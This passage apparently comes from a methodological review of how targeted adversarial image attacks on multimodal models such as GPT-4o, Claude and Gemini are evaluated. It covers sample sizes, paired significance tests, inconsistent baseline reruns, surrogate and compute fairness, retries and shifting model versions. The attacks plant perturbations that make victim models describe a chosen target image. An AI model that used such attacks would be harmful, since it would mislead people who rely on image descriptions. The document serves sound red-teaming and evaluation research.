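- **An easier subset.** The 100 images may happen to suit the attacks. M-Attack's rate on GPT-4o stayed between 93% and 97% when Li, Zhao and colleagues changed the optimiser or used somewhat different step sizes, so the 95% wasn't one lucky run. But AnyAttack did no better on the subset against GPT-4o and 17 points better against Gemini, which an easier subset alone doesn't explain well.
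- **Different pairs.** The same source images may have had other targets. Li, Zhao and colleagues don't say whether the 100 images belong to the 1,000. Jia and colleagues describe theirs only as randomly selected.
- **A changed model.** Both papers' tables call the victim "GPT-4o", a name that covers several versions. However, M-Attack scored 86.8% on 1,000 images in both papers, so GPT-4o seems to have been fairly stable between those two runs.
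- **Changed settings.** For Claude 3.5, the main 100-image comparison used a smaller step size than most other tests in the paper. With the usual step size, the rate is 26% and the gap falls to 1.8 standard errors.

An easier subset is probably the best explanation for M-Attack on GPT-4o, but only the lists of pairs could confirm it.

Small subsets aren't always this misleading. Yuan and colleagues say that their 100-pair pilot matches the full set to within three points. That is true of the average over three victim models, which was 60.0% in the pilot and 57.4% on the full set. The gap was also within three points on GPT-5.4 (43% against 44.5%), but it was larger on Claude Opus 4.6 (82% against 76.8%) and Gemini 3 Flash (55% against 50.8%). None of these gaps is larger than 1.3 standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance.

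A success rate measured on a subset of images needs a baseline from the same subset. Jia and colleagues tested whether JPEG compression of the adversarial image weakens the attack, and M-Attack scored 60% on GPT-4o after compression. Every success rate in that test is a whole percentage, so it probably used 100 images. M-Attack's rate on 100 uncompressed images was 73%, so if those were the same images, compression lowered the success rate by 13 points. Comparing the 60% with the 60.3% in the main table would make compression seem to have no effect.

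### Testing an eight-point lead

On 100 images, FOA-Attack succeeded 81 times on GPT-4o and M-Attack 73 times. If each method had its own random sample of images, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

or 5.9 points. The 95% interval for FOA-Attack's lead would run from about −4 to 20 points, so chance could explain the lead.

The comparison table suggests that both methods attacked the same images, and in that case the evaluator can compare them pair by pair. McNemar's test does this. It leaves out the pairs on which both methods succeed or both fail, because those pairs don't favour either method. Let $b$ be the number of pairs on which only FOA-Attack succeeds and $c$ the number on which only M-Attack does. If the methods are equally good, each of these $b + c$ pairs is like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability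 of a split at least this uneven, in either direction. For $b > c$,

$$p = 2\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if $p$ is below 0.05. The published totals fix $b - c$ at 8, but not $b$ or $c$:

| Only FOA-Attack succeeds | Only M-Attack succeeds | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
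| 11 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 14 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 27 | 19 | 0.30 |

All five rows give the same success rates, 81% and 73%, so a reader of the paper can't tell whether the evidence for FOA-Attack's lead is strong or weak. The last row is the most even split possible, because FOA-Attack failed on only 19 images.

Miller gives a paired standard error that also works for average scores:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,\rho}$$

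where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two methods' results on the same pairs. It is 2.7 points for the 8–0 split and 4.4 points for the 14–6 split. Miller recommends publishing the paired standard error and the correlation, which would add only two numbers per comparison.

On the full 1,000 pairs, FOA-Attack leads M-Attack by 14.8 points on GPT-4o, which is about seven standard errors even without pairing the results. FOA-Attack was therefore better in this test, but the 100-image totals alone couldn't establish that, so a difference that isn't significant in a small sample may still be real and large.

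### FOA-Attack's component tests

Jia and colleagues tested which parts of FOA-Attack matter by removing one at a time and repeating the attack on 100 images. The table also gives the smallest p-value possible for each pair of totals, which occurs when the full version succeeds on every image where the reduced version does.

| Version | GPT-4o | Smallest possible p | Claude 3.5 | Smallest possible p |
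|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FOA-Attack | 81% | – | 16% | – |
| Without the whole-image term | 78% | 0.25 | 14% | 0.50 |
| Without the regional term | 76% | 0.06 | 12% | 0.13 |
| Without adaptive weighting of surrogates | 79% | 0.50 | 13% | 0.25 |

None of the six differences can be significant at the 5% level, whatever the results on individual pairs, because significance requires a lead of at least six images. A 6–0 split gives p = 0.03, and a 5–0 split gives p = 0.06.

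All six removals lowered the rate, which is mild evidence that the components help. The evidence is weaker than six independent comparisons would provide, because the three comparisons for each victim model use the same run of the full version. If that run scored high by chance, all three removals would seem harmful.

The paper also tests how many groups of image regions FOA-Attack should match. Adding one stage raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 81% to 83% and the computing time from 217 to 315 minutes. Adding another raised them to 84% and 410 minutes. Together, the two stages added three successful images and about three hours of computing. The gain could be real, because later stages only run when earlier ones fail, but the test is too small to estimate its size.

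Yuan and colleagues ran their component tests on all 1,000 pairs. Removing either of FRA-Attack's two main components lowered the rate on GPT-5.4 by 5.5 or 5.8 points, roughly 2.5 standard errors if the calculation ignores that both versions were run on the same pairs. On Claude Opus 4.6 the losses were 4.1 and 2.8 points. On Gemini 3 Flash, removing one component lowered the rate by 2.7 points and removing the other raised it by 2.3, both within about 1.2 standard errors of zero. Even with 1,000 pairs, some of these effects remain uncertain unless the evaluator compares the versions pair by pair.

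### How many pairs a comparison needs

An evaluator can estimate the necessary sample size before starting. The usual aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a significant difference if the true difference has a given size $\delta$. When the two methods attack separate samples of pairs and have true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each sample needs

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{\delta^2}$$

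The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% power. If both methods attack the same pairs, the numerator of the fraction falls by $2\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. The right-hand column assumes $\rho = 0.5$.

| True rates | Separate samples, pairs per method | Same pairs for both methods |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | 350 | 180 |
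| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 730 |
| 60% and 63% | 4,100 | 2,060 |

Pairing also halves the number of source–target pairs to collect, because both methods are tested on the same set. The saving grows as the two methods' results become more correlated. If the results differ on only 10% of pairs, about 310 pairs are enough to detect a five-point gap. A 10% disagreement rate may be realistic for two versions of the same attack, but an evaluator needs pilot data to know.

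The formula also gives the smallest gap that a fixed sample can detect. For rates near 60%, 100 pairs can detect a gap of about 18 percentage points with 80% power, or 13 with pairing and a correlation of 0.5. With 1,000 pairs, the smallest detectable gap is about 6 points, or 4 with pairing.

Miller is more optimistic about language-model tests in general. In his example, 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference, and he suggests at least 1,000 for new tests. He assumes scores that can take any value between 0 and 1 and have no random error. A success rule produces only 0 or 1, so individual results vary more. Comparing AvgSim instead of success rates could therefore require fewer pairs, but two quite different attacks can have the same AvgSim.

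### Variation between images, responses and seeds

An evaluator who repeats the test can get a different rate for at least three reasons. A new set of pairs may be easier or harder. The victim model may describe the same image differently the second time. The attack may also produce a different adversarial image from the same pair, because methods such as M-Attack crop the image at random, and a number called the random seed determines those crops.

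Miller separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers. For a transfer test, let $x_i$ be the probability that a response to adversarial image $i$ counts as a success. If the evaluator collects $K$ responses to each of $n$ images and averages them, the variance of the measured rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)$$

Extra responses reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the first term is $1/12$ and the second is $1/(6K)$. A test with 100 images then has a standard error of 5.0 points with one response per image and 3.2 points with ten. Using the same 1,000 queries on 1,000 different images reduces it to 1.6 points. If most adversarial images either always work or never do, repeated responses help even less.

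Miller advises against trying to reduce noise by setting the victim's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, to zero. At that setting, an image that used to produce the target description 60% of the time might produce it every time, and one that did so 40% of the time might never produce it. In a simple version of his example, with true-or-false answers, the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The responses become repeatable without making the test more precise, and the test now measures the model at a setting that users may not have.

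Once the sample is large, the choice of random seed affects the measured success rate about as much as the choice of images. Yuan and colleagues repeated each attack on the same pairs with several seeds, and the rates changed by two to three percentage points. Their tables are presented as averages over the seeds, but in most of their 100-pair tests that list victim models separately, the rates are whole percentages or fit a whole number of successes out of 99. Those results probably come from single runs, because an average over several seeds would rarely come out that way.

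The binomial standard error includes all three kinds of variation if each pair has its own random choices and one response. Error bars from repeated seeds on fixed pairs leave out the variation between images, so they are too narrow for a claim about other images, though appropriate for a claim about those particular 1,000 pairs. According to the checklist in *AHELM*, authors should state which source of variation their error bars capture, and here the source can change the width of the bars considerably.

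### Repeated targets and chosen subsets

The formulas so far assume that the pairs are independent. They aren't if several source images share a target, because some targets are easier to plant than others. A picture of two dogs on a sofa may work with almost any source, while a cluttered market stall may work with none. If each target appears in $m$ pairs and the results for one target have a correlation of $r$, the variance grows by a factor of about

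$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

If 100 targets are used ten times each and results for the same target have a correlation of 0.2, the sampling variance is 2.8 times what it would be with independent pairs, so 1,000 pairs are as informative as about 360 independent ones.

Miller handles this with clustered standard errors, which account for how similarly results within each group deviate from the mean. In his examples from language tests, where several questions share a text or are translations of each other, the clustered standard error is between 1.1 and 3 times the ordinary one. Yuan and colleagues avoid repeated targets by drawing them without replacement. Clustering is more clearly needed in the Flickr30K test by Li, Xu and colleagues, which appears to give each response five scores. Treating those scores as independent could make the standard error too small by a factor of up to 2.2.

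When testing every image pair is too expensive, the choice of subset matters. A random sample is unbiased but can include too many easy pairs by chance. A stratified sample reduces that risk by dividing the pairs into groups and sampling each in proportion to its size. Suppose half of the pairs are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a rate of 30%. A random sample of 100 pairs estimates the overall success rate with a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. Sampling exactly 50 pairs from each half lowers the error to 3.9 points, about what a random sample of 160 pairs would give.

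The evaluator needs to form the groups without looking at the results under test, for example by success on an older victim model or by the similarity of the source and target. If these criteria don't predict success, stratifying gains almost nothing but does little harm. Taking the first 100 pairs, as Yuan and colleagues did for the weak attacks, is as good as a random draw only if the list is in random order.

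### Many comparisons in one table

A table with dozens of rates allows so many comparisons that some will look significant by chance. Yuan and colleagues' main table has eight attacks and six victims, which allows 168 comparisons between attacks on the same victim. If no attack were better than any other, about eight of these comparisons would still have p-values below 0.05 on average.

FRA-Attack has the highest rate on all six victims. Its leads over the runner-up, M-Attack-V2, vary widely:

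| Victim | FRA-Attack's lead | Lead in standard errors, without pairing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 points | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.6 points | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.3 points | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0 points | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.3 points | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.5 points | 0.7 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For these six comparisons, a lead has to exceed 2.64 standard errors to be significant. The leads on both Claude models and GPT-5.4 exceed that threshold, the lead on GPT-5.2 falls just short, and the leads on the two Gemini models fall well short. All attacks used the same image pairs, so a paired test would probably make the GPT-5.2 lead significant and might do the same for Gemini 3 Flash.

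Choosing the best of several settings can also inflate the reported success rate. Suppose ten versions of an attack each have a true success rate of 60%, and each is tested on its own 100 images. The best of the ten will score about 67% or 68% on average, so reporting that score would overstate the version's success rate by seven or eight points. The effect is smaller when the versions share images, but it doesn't disappear. Yuan and colleagues tested six strengths of one filter on 100 pairs and chose the one that scored 69.0%, while the neighbouring strengths scored 65.0% and 63.0%. Their choice may well be right, but a fair test of it would use pairs that played no part in the selection.

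### Publishing results pair by pair

Most of these problems would be easy to check if papers published a file with one row per image pair, listing the source and target images and the judge score for every attack, victim model and seed. Anyone could then run McNemar's test, compute clustered standard errors or see whether a 100-image subset was unusually easy.

Li, Zhao and colleagues have released their adversarial images and code, and Yuan and colleagues promise their code, seed list and results for each seed. Both help, but code and images can't replace the outcome for each pair, because nobody can collect a closed model's responses again once its provider retires it. After that, only the published totals remain. For 1,000 pairs, eight attacks and six victims, the complete file would hold 48,000 scores per seed, which would fit in a spreadsheet.

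## Comparing attack methods on equal terms

FOA-Attack beats M-Attack by 14.8 percentage points on GPT-4o, which is too large a gap to be chance. But the gap could still come from a difference other than the method, such as more computing time or a second try at difficult images. An evaluator can credit the method only if everything else is the same for both attacks.

This is hard even when one team runs every attack. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, introduce a method called PRAF-Attack and rerun seven older ones alongside it. Their study and the earlier ones differ in many conditions, some of them within a single comparison:

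| Condition | Example of a difference |
|---|---|
| Image pairs | Yuan and colleagues tested weak attacks on 100 pairs and strong ones on 1,000 |
| Perturbation budget | AdvDiffVLM, which makes its images with a diffusion model, doesn't keep to 16/255 |
| Surrogates | M-Attack uses three, PRAF-Attack five |
| Computing time | FOA-Attack takes more than twice as long per image as M-Attack |
| Number of attempts | FOA-Attack tries again after a failure, M-Attack doesn't |
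| Victim model | "GPT-4o" can mean any of several snapshots |
| Prompt | Some papers ask for a description, others for one sentence of at most 20 words |
| Judge and threshold | GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini as judge, 0.3 or 0.5 as threshold |

Li, Zhao and colleagues report that AdvDiffVLM changed pixel values by 0.064 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 16/255 allows a change of at most 0.063 to any single value, so AdvDiffVLM must have exceeded it. Even with larger changes than its rivals were allowed, it succeeded on only 2% of images on GPT-4o.

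If one team tests all the methods at about the same time, the victim, prompt, judge and threshold are usually the same for every method. But the team still has to run other people's methods correctly, and the published reruns suggest that teams often get this wrong.

### Reruns of the same baseline

Four papers report success rates on GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.5, each on 1,000 pairs:

| Method | Li, Zhao and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Li, Xu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
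|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 8.2% | 8.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| AdvDiffVLM | – | 2.3% | – | 29.1% |
| M-Attack | 61.4% | 60.3% | 57.6% | 68.1% |
| FOA-Attack | – | 75.1% | 63.9% | 71.2% |
| MPCAttack | – | – | 78.4% | 87.9% |

The rates for the three strong methods vary by about 10 points. Those for AnyAttack and AdvDiffVLM differ by a factor of ten or more.

A different threshold can't explain AnyAttack's lower success rate, because its AvgSim, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell, from 0.15 in Jia and colleagues' test to 0.03 in Li, Xu and colleagues'. The lower AvgSim also rules out a misplaced decimal point in the success rate. A change in GPT-4o is unlikely to be the main cause, because the drop is even larger on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with fixed weights. AnyAttack's success rate on that model fell from 37.5% to 1.2%, while M-Attack's fell by only about 8 points.

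So the cause is probably specific to AnyAttack. It produces its images with a trained generator, and the teams may have used different releases of the generator. The two papers with high rates cite the 2024 preprint of AnyAttack, while the two with low rates cite the 2025 conference version. The prompt might also explain the difference, since both low rates on GPT-4o come from tests that asked for a single short sentence. A paragraph-long description might include a faint trace of the target that a 20-word description would leave out. Li, Xu and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, so both explanations are guesses.

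AttackVLM's results vary even more. With the CLIP version called Laion as its surrogate and a threshold of 0.3, it succeeds against GPT-4o on 2% of images in Li, Zhao and colleagues' test and 69.9% in Jia and colleagues'. The first test had 100 images and the second 1,000, but the gap is too large to be sampling error. Step size, the amount by which an attack may change a pixel in one step, doesn't seem to be the cause either. Li, Zhao and colleagues tried five step sizes for AttackVLM with another surrogate, and its success rate on GPT-4o never exceeded 3%.

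Random cropping, which M-Attack largely depends on, might explain the difference between the two AttackVLM results. If the rerun applied the same cropping to AttackVLM, it tested something close to M-Attack with one surrogate. Jia and colleagues don't mention this or any other reason. Both teams have released code, so running the two versions of AttackVLM on the same pairs should settle the question.

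At a threshold of 0.3, M-Attack leads AttackVLM with Laion by 93 points in the original paper and by 17 in the rerun. Going by the original result, M-Attack seems to have made a nearly useless approach work, whereas the rerun suggests that it improved one that already worked fairly well.

Reruns on open models can disagree just as badly. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, M-Attack scores 52.6% in Jia and colleagues' test, 17.3% in Li, Xu and colleagues' and 53.8% in Wang and colleagues'. FOA-Attack scores 70.7%, 20.0% and 56.8% in the same three tests. Even MPCAttack scores far lower in its developers' own test (32.5%) than in the later rerun (76.5%). All three methods score low in the same paper, so the cause is probably something they share there, perhaps how the software resized images before passing them to the model. Such an error can leave the ranking intact, as it did here. A fault in only one baseline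 is harder to detect because it doesn't shift every method's score, and it directly inflates or shrinks another method's lead over that baseline.

A method's measured lead also depends on who runs the comparison. FOA-Attack beats M-Attack on GPT-4o by 14.8 points in its own paper, by 6.3 in the paper by Li, Xu and colleagues, and by 3.1 in the one by Wang and colleagues. Developers know best how to get good results from their own method, and rivals have little reason to tune it. The true advantage may well lie between these numbers.

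### Keyword results that look copied

As noted earlier, the FOA-Attack paper's keyword rates for M-Attack are identical to those in the M-Attack paper. It also lists 63 keyword rates for older attacks, and 58 of them equal the M-Attack paper's. Eighteen of these matches are zeros, which two separate runs could easily both produce. But 40 of the other 45 rates also match exactly, and the remaining five differ by only one to three points. Separate runs would be very unlikely to agree this often, even on the same images.

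Jia and colleagues' two results for AttackVLM with Laion also probably come from different adversarial images. In their judge-based test on GPT-4o, 14.6% of responses pass a threshold of 0.8, which means the same subject as the target and a closely related description. A response that close to the target should nearly always contain at least one keyword, but in their keyword table only 7% of responses do.

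If the rates were copied, the keyword table compares FOA-Attack with runs from another study, possibly on other images and with other keywords. The step sizes would also differ, because Jia and colleagues give 1/255 and M-Attack's original results on Claude 3.5 used 0.75/255. At 1/255, M-Attack matches at least one keyword on 24% of images instead of 31%. FOA-Attack matches at least one on 37%, so using the copied rate would reduce its lead from 13 points to the 6 in the table.

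Reusing published numbers saves a lot of labelling and avoids the risk of botching a rerun. A note beside each copied rate would be enough to prevent confusion.

### Success within several attempts

FOA-Attack sorts regions of the two images into groups and matches the groups. It starts with three groups and, according to Jia and colleagues, increases the number if the attack fails. They tested longer and longer sequences of settings on 100 images:

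| Method and settings | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 73% | 10% | 90 minutes |
| FOA-Attack, 3 groups | 76% | 12% | 113 minutes |
| FOA-Attack, 3 then 5 | 81% | 16% | 217 minutes |
| FOA-Attack, 3, 5, then 8 | 83% | 17% | 315 minutes |
| FOA-Attack, 3, 5, 8, then 10 | 84% | 18% | 410 minutes |

The default version of FOA-Attack uses two settings, so its 81% success rate allows two attempts per image, while M-Attack's 73% allows only one. On first attempts alone, FOA-Attack leads by 3 percentage points.

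M-Attack might gain about as much from a retry. The second setting turned 5 of FOA-Attack's 24 failures on GPT-4o into successes. If a second M-Attack run, with new random crops, succeeded on the same share of its 27 failures, M-Attack would reach about 79%. With four attempts each, the same reasoning gives 82% for M-Attack and 84% for FOA-Attack. Nobody has published this run, but it would show whether the gain comes from the additional groups or just the additional tries.

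In general, if a fresh attempt on pair $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ and attempts are independent, the expected success rate within $k$ attempts is

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-(1-p_i)^k\big)$$

If every pair had a 76% chance, two attempts would succeed on 94% of pairs. FOA-Attack reached only 81%, so most of its failures are on pairs that stay difficult. An evaluator who makes $n$ attempts on each pair, $c_i$ of them successful, can estimate the rate for any $k$ up to $n$ by averaging

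$$1-\binom{n-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

over the pairs. This uses all the attempts and gives the first-attempt rate at $k=1$.

It also matters which model is used to judge whether an attempt failed. Jia and colleagues don't name it, and their written algorithm covers a single run with no check for failure. The computing times suggest that they repeated the attempts that failed on Claude 3.5. One run over 100 images takes 113 minutes, so repeating only the 24 failures on GPT-4o would take about 27 minutes, while repeating the 88 failures on Claude 3.5 would take about 99. The second setting added 104 minutes. For the third and fourth settings, repeating the Claude 3.5 failures would add about 95 and 94 minutes, and the reported increases are 98 and 95.

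The times therefore fit a procedure that retried whenever the image failed on Claude 3.5, or on either of the two victim models. They would also fit a procedure that retried after a failed check on the surrogate models, if most images failed that check, so they don't prove that retries depended on the victims' responses.

If the victim model's responses help decide which image the attacker finally uses, the result no longer measures pure transfer. The feedback is slight, one yes or no per attempt, but it still requires access to the victim before the attack. If an open model makes the decision instead, the test still measures transfer, however many attempts it allows.

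Sending the *same* image again measures only how much the victim's wording varies, so evaluators should report it separately from attempts with new images.

### Unequal surrogates and computing time

Wang and colleagues ran each older method with the default settings from its own paper, which they describe as a fair comparison. This does let every method compete in the form its makers chose. It also means that the methods use different surrogates:

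| Method | Surrogates | Seconds per image | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | Three versions of CLIP | 105 | 23.0% | 44.2% |
| FOA-Attack | Three versions of CLIP | 245 | 27.6% | 50.7% |
| MPCAttack | The same three, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 | 85 | 38.3% | 67.1% |
| PRAF-Attack | The same five as MPCAttack | 109 | 60.8% | 69.2% |

On Claude 4.6, PRAF-Attack leads M-Attack by 25 points but leads MPCAttack, which uses the same surrogates as PRAF-Attack, by only 2. Much of the lead over M-Attack may therefore come from the surrogates. On GPT-5.4, PRAF-Attack leads MPCAttack by 22.5 points, so the method itself seems to matter there. When Wang and colleagues removed the step that selects which intermediate layers of the surrogates to match, but kept the same surrogates, success on GPT-5.4 fell from 69% to 36% in a test on 100 pairs.

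Li, Xu and colleagues tested the effect of surrogates more directly by giving the two older methods the same kinds of surrogate that MPCAttack uses. These are the targeted success rates on four open models:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | GLM-4.1V-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack, own surrogates | 20.0% | 72.3% | 63.8% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| FOA-Attack, MPCAttack's surrogates | 32.7% | 84.3% | 72.9% | 42.4% | 58.1% |
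| MPCAttack | 32.5% | 88.7% | 73.9% | 58.2% | 63.3% |

When the attacks use equal surrogates, MPCAttack's average lead shrinks from 14.7 points to 5.3, so roughly two thirds of the original lead came from the surrogates. Most of the remaining lead comes from the victim model GLM-4.1V-9B. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MPCAttack is level with the upgraded FOA-Attack, although the paper describes it as ahead of all baselines by a clear margin. The paper does not report an equal-surrogate test on closed models, where MPCAttack leads by an average of 15.7 points in the main table.

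An attack can also transfer better to victims from the same family as one of its surrogates. In Wang and colleagues' tests on open models, MPCAttack beats M-Attack-V2 by 12.7 points on InternVL3-78B and by 6.3 on InternVL3.5-14B, but by only 1.4 to 5.0 points on the four victims outside the InternVL family. MPCAttack's surrogates include a small InternVL model, which probably explains some of the difference. No single set of surrogates is best for all victims. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced one version of CLIP with BLIP-2, M-Attack improved on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 but got worse on Claude 3.5.

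To separate the effect of the method from that of its surrogates, an evaluator needs four runs, pairing both the old and new methods with both the old and new surrogates. These runs require modest resources if the evaluator tests on open victim models first.

Methods given the same number of optimisation steps can still use different amounts of computing time, because a step can take more work in one method than in another. FOA-Attack and M-Attack both take 300 steps, but FOA-Attack needs about 2.3 times as long in Wang and colleagues' measurements and 2.4 times as long in Jia and colleagues'. In that time, M-Attack could run twice or continue past 300 steps. With 200 more steps, its success rate on GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.3 came close to 100% in Li, Zhao and colleagues' test.

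Absolute running times aren't comparable between papers. M-Attack takes 54 seconds per image in one paper and 105 in another, although both used A100 graphics processors. Time per image also leaves out preparation. AnyAttack needs only microseconds per image because its generator was trained beforehand on a collection of 400 million images.

### Baselines in a reduced form

A comparison can also remove part of a baseline's method. When Yuan and colleagues compared M-Attack-V2 with FRA-Attack, they switched off the step in which M-Attack-V2 retrieves additional images related to the target. Every method then worked from one target image, which kept the inputs equal, but the result no longer describes M-Attack-V2 as it was designed.

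Retrieval seems to have had little effect, at least on GPT-5.4. M-Attack-V2 scored about 38% without retrieval in Yuan and colleagues' test, compared with 36.9% for the default version in Wang and colleagues'. M-Attack's rates on that model are nearly equal in the two studies (23.4% and 23.0%), which makes the comparison reasonable, though not conclusive. Running M-Attack-V2 with and without retrieval on the same pairs would provide better evidence.

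Yuan and colleagues tested the weak attacks on only 100 pairs, but that is enough to rank a method that succeeds on 45% of pairs above one that succeeds on none. However, researchers may give low success rates little scrutiny. AdvDiffVLM's success rate on GPT-5.4 was at most 1% in Yuan and colleagues' test but 11.6% in Wang and colleagues'. The small sample can't explain that gap, so at least one of the two studies probably didn't run the attack as its developers intended.

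### Settings tuned on the reported victims

Most attacks have settings that someone must choose. If the developers choose them using results on the same victim model they later report, the attack has been tuned to that victim, and picking the best of several results also inflates the reported score.

Li, Zhao and colleagues did this openly. They tried five step sizes and chose 0.75 for Claude 3.5 because it generally worked better there:

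| Step size | GPT-4o, judge threshold 0.3 | Claude 3.5, at least one keyword |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 71% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 31% |
| 1 | 95% | 24% |
| 2 | 97% | 21% |

The best step size differs between the two victims, so an attacker who must use one setting for both loses some success. Choosing an optimisation algorithm involves a similar trade-off. One alternative algorithm raised M-Attack's success on Gemini 2.0 from 78% to 91% but lowered it on Claude 3.5 from 29% to 20%. If a paper reported results using the best setting for each victim, no single version of the attack would achieve all of them.

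Jia and colleagues tuned two of FOA-Attack's settings on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are also in the main results. They didn't tune on GPT-4.1, where FOA-Attack's lead over M-Attack is slightly larger, at 16.5 points. GPT-4.1 may resemble GPT-4o, but FOA-Attack also leads by 8.6 points on Gemini 2.0 and 6.9 on Claude 3.7. Tuning therefore can't explain most of the advantage, though the second attempt may still contribute to it.

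Li, Xu and colleagues examined MPCAttack's settings on open models. This takes more planning than adjusting the attack directly on the closed model, and settings that suit open models may work less well on a closed one. The advantage is that the closed models used for testing don't influence the choice of settings. Baselines need to be tuned in the same way. If the new method gets twenty trial settings and the old one keeps its defaults, the comparison partly measures the difference in tuning.

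## Comparing closed models whose versions change

Evaluators can usually rerun an old attack, but often not on the same victim model. Providers release new models under similar names, and they can change the software around a model without renaming it. If M-Attack succeeds less often this year than last year, the cause could be a new model, different image processing, a different judge or different image pairs.

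### What a product name covers

A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model, while an alias is a name whose underlying version the provider can change. A results table that lists only "GPT-4o" and "Claude-3.5" doesn't identify which versions were tested. In 2024, OpenAI released snapshots of GPT-4o in May, August and November, and Anthropic released versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and October. Wang and colleagues list a victim model as "Claude-4.6", although Anthropic has both an Opus and a Sonnet model with that number.

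A snapshot fixes the model but not the rest of the service:

| Part of the service | What can change | Possible effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image processing | Resizing, compression, cutting the image into tiles | Weakens the pixel changes or removes them |
| System prompt | Instructions that the model receives before the user's question | Makes descriptions longer, shorter or more cautious |
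| Sampling and reasoning settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, maximum length | Changes how much responses vary, or cuts them off |
| Filters | Checks on the image or the response | Turn a description into a refusal |

Chat products and APIs can differ in all of these. In a chat product, the provider usually writes the system prompt and may also decide which model answers. API users control more of the settings. Wang and colleagues queried the official APIs, so their rates don't necessarily apply to the chat products. The M-Attack paper includes screenshots of successful attacks in chat interfaces, which show that the attack can work there but not how often.

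Resizing matters because an attack spreads its changes over thousands of pixels. Suppose an attack raises one pixel value by 16 and lowers its neighbour by 16. If the service halves the image size by averaging neighbouring pixels, the two changes cancel out. Broader patterns survive, so how much resizing weakens an attack depends on the attack's pattern.

Jia, Qin and colleagues processed adversarial images in several ways before sending them to six commercial models, with 100 pairs per model. A median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of a 3-by-3 neighbourhood, lowered the average success rate from 63.8% to 34.3% for M-Attack-V2 and from 85.5% to 60.5% for IAU-FOA. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered the rates by only 8 and 5 percentage points, respectively. If a provider added a step like the median filter, success rates could fall by 25 to 30 points without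 any change to the model.

### Noticing that an alias has changed

Outsiders can't see an update behind an alias, but they can check whether the responses have changed. An evaluator could send the same 50 images every week and collect ten responses to each. A permutation test then compares two weeks:

1. Measure how similar the responses to each image are within a week and between the two weeks, using a fixed text encoder.
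2. Calculate $D$, the average similarity within weeks minus the average similarity between weeks. If nothing has changed, $D$ should be close to zero.
3. Shuffle the week labels among the responses to each image and calculate $D$ again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Count how often the shuffled labels give a $D$ at least as large as the real one. If this happens in only 10 of 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is about 0.01.

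The test is most sensitive when it uses adversarial images that succeed about half the time. If an update multiplies the odds of success on every adversarial image by 1.65, an image that worked half the time will now work 62% of the time, while one that worked 99% of the time will reach only 99.4%. The set should also include unaltered images. If the model's descriptions of those stay the same while its responses to adversarial images change, new image processing is one plausible cause.

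The test can't identify the cause of a change, though, because a new system prompt and a new model can both change the wording of every response. Evaluators should use a dated snapshot when they can choose one, and use this test mainly for products that offer only an alias.

### GPT-4o measured a year apart

GPT-4o may not be stable enough to serve as a reference for newer models, because M-Attack's measured success rate on it changed between 2025 and 2026. At a threshold of 0.5, the rate rose from 60.3% of 1,000 pairs in the FOA-Attack paper (2025) to 68.1% in Wang and colleagues' test (2026), a difference of about 3.6 standard errors. At a threshold of 0.8, the two rates were close, at 23.6% and 22.4%.

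A model that can't have changed makes a better reference. Both teams also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with fixed weights. If the success rate on such an anchor model changes, the cause must lie in the test, for example in the pairs, the prompt, the software or the judge. Subtracting the anchor's change from the victim's gives a rough correction:

$$\Delta = (V_{2026} - V_{2025}) - (A_{2026} - A_{2025})$$

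where $V$ is the success rate on the victim and $A$ the rate on the anchor.

| Attack and threshold | GPT-4o, 2025 → 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 2025 → 2026 | $\Delta$, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, 0.5 | 60.3% → 68.1% | 52.6% → 53.8% | +6.6 |
| M-Attack, 0.7 | 38.8% → 38.3% | 35.4% → 26.6% | +8.3 |
| M-Attack, 0.8 | 23.6% → 22.4% | 19.6% → 12.8% | +5.6 |
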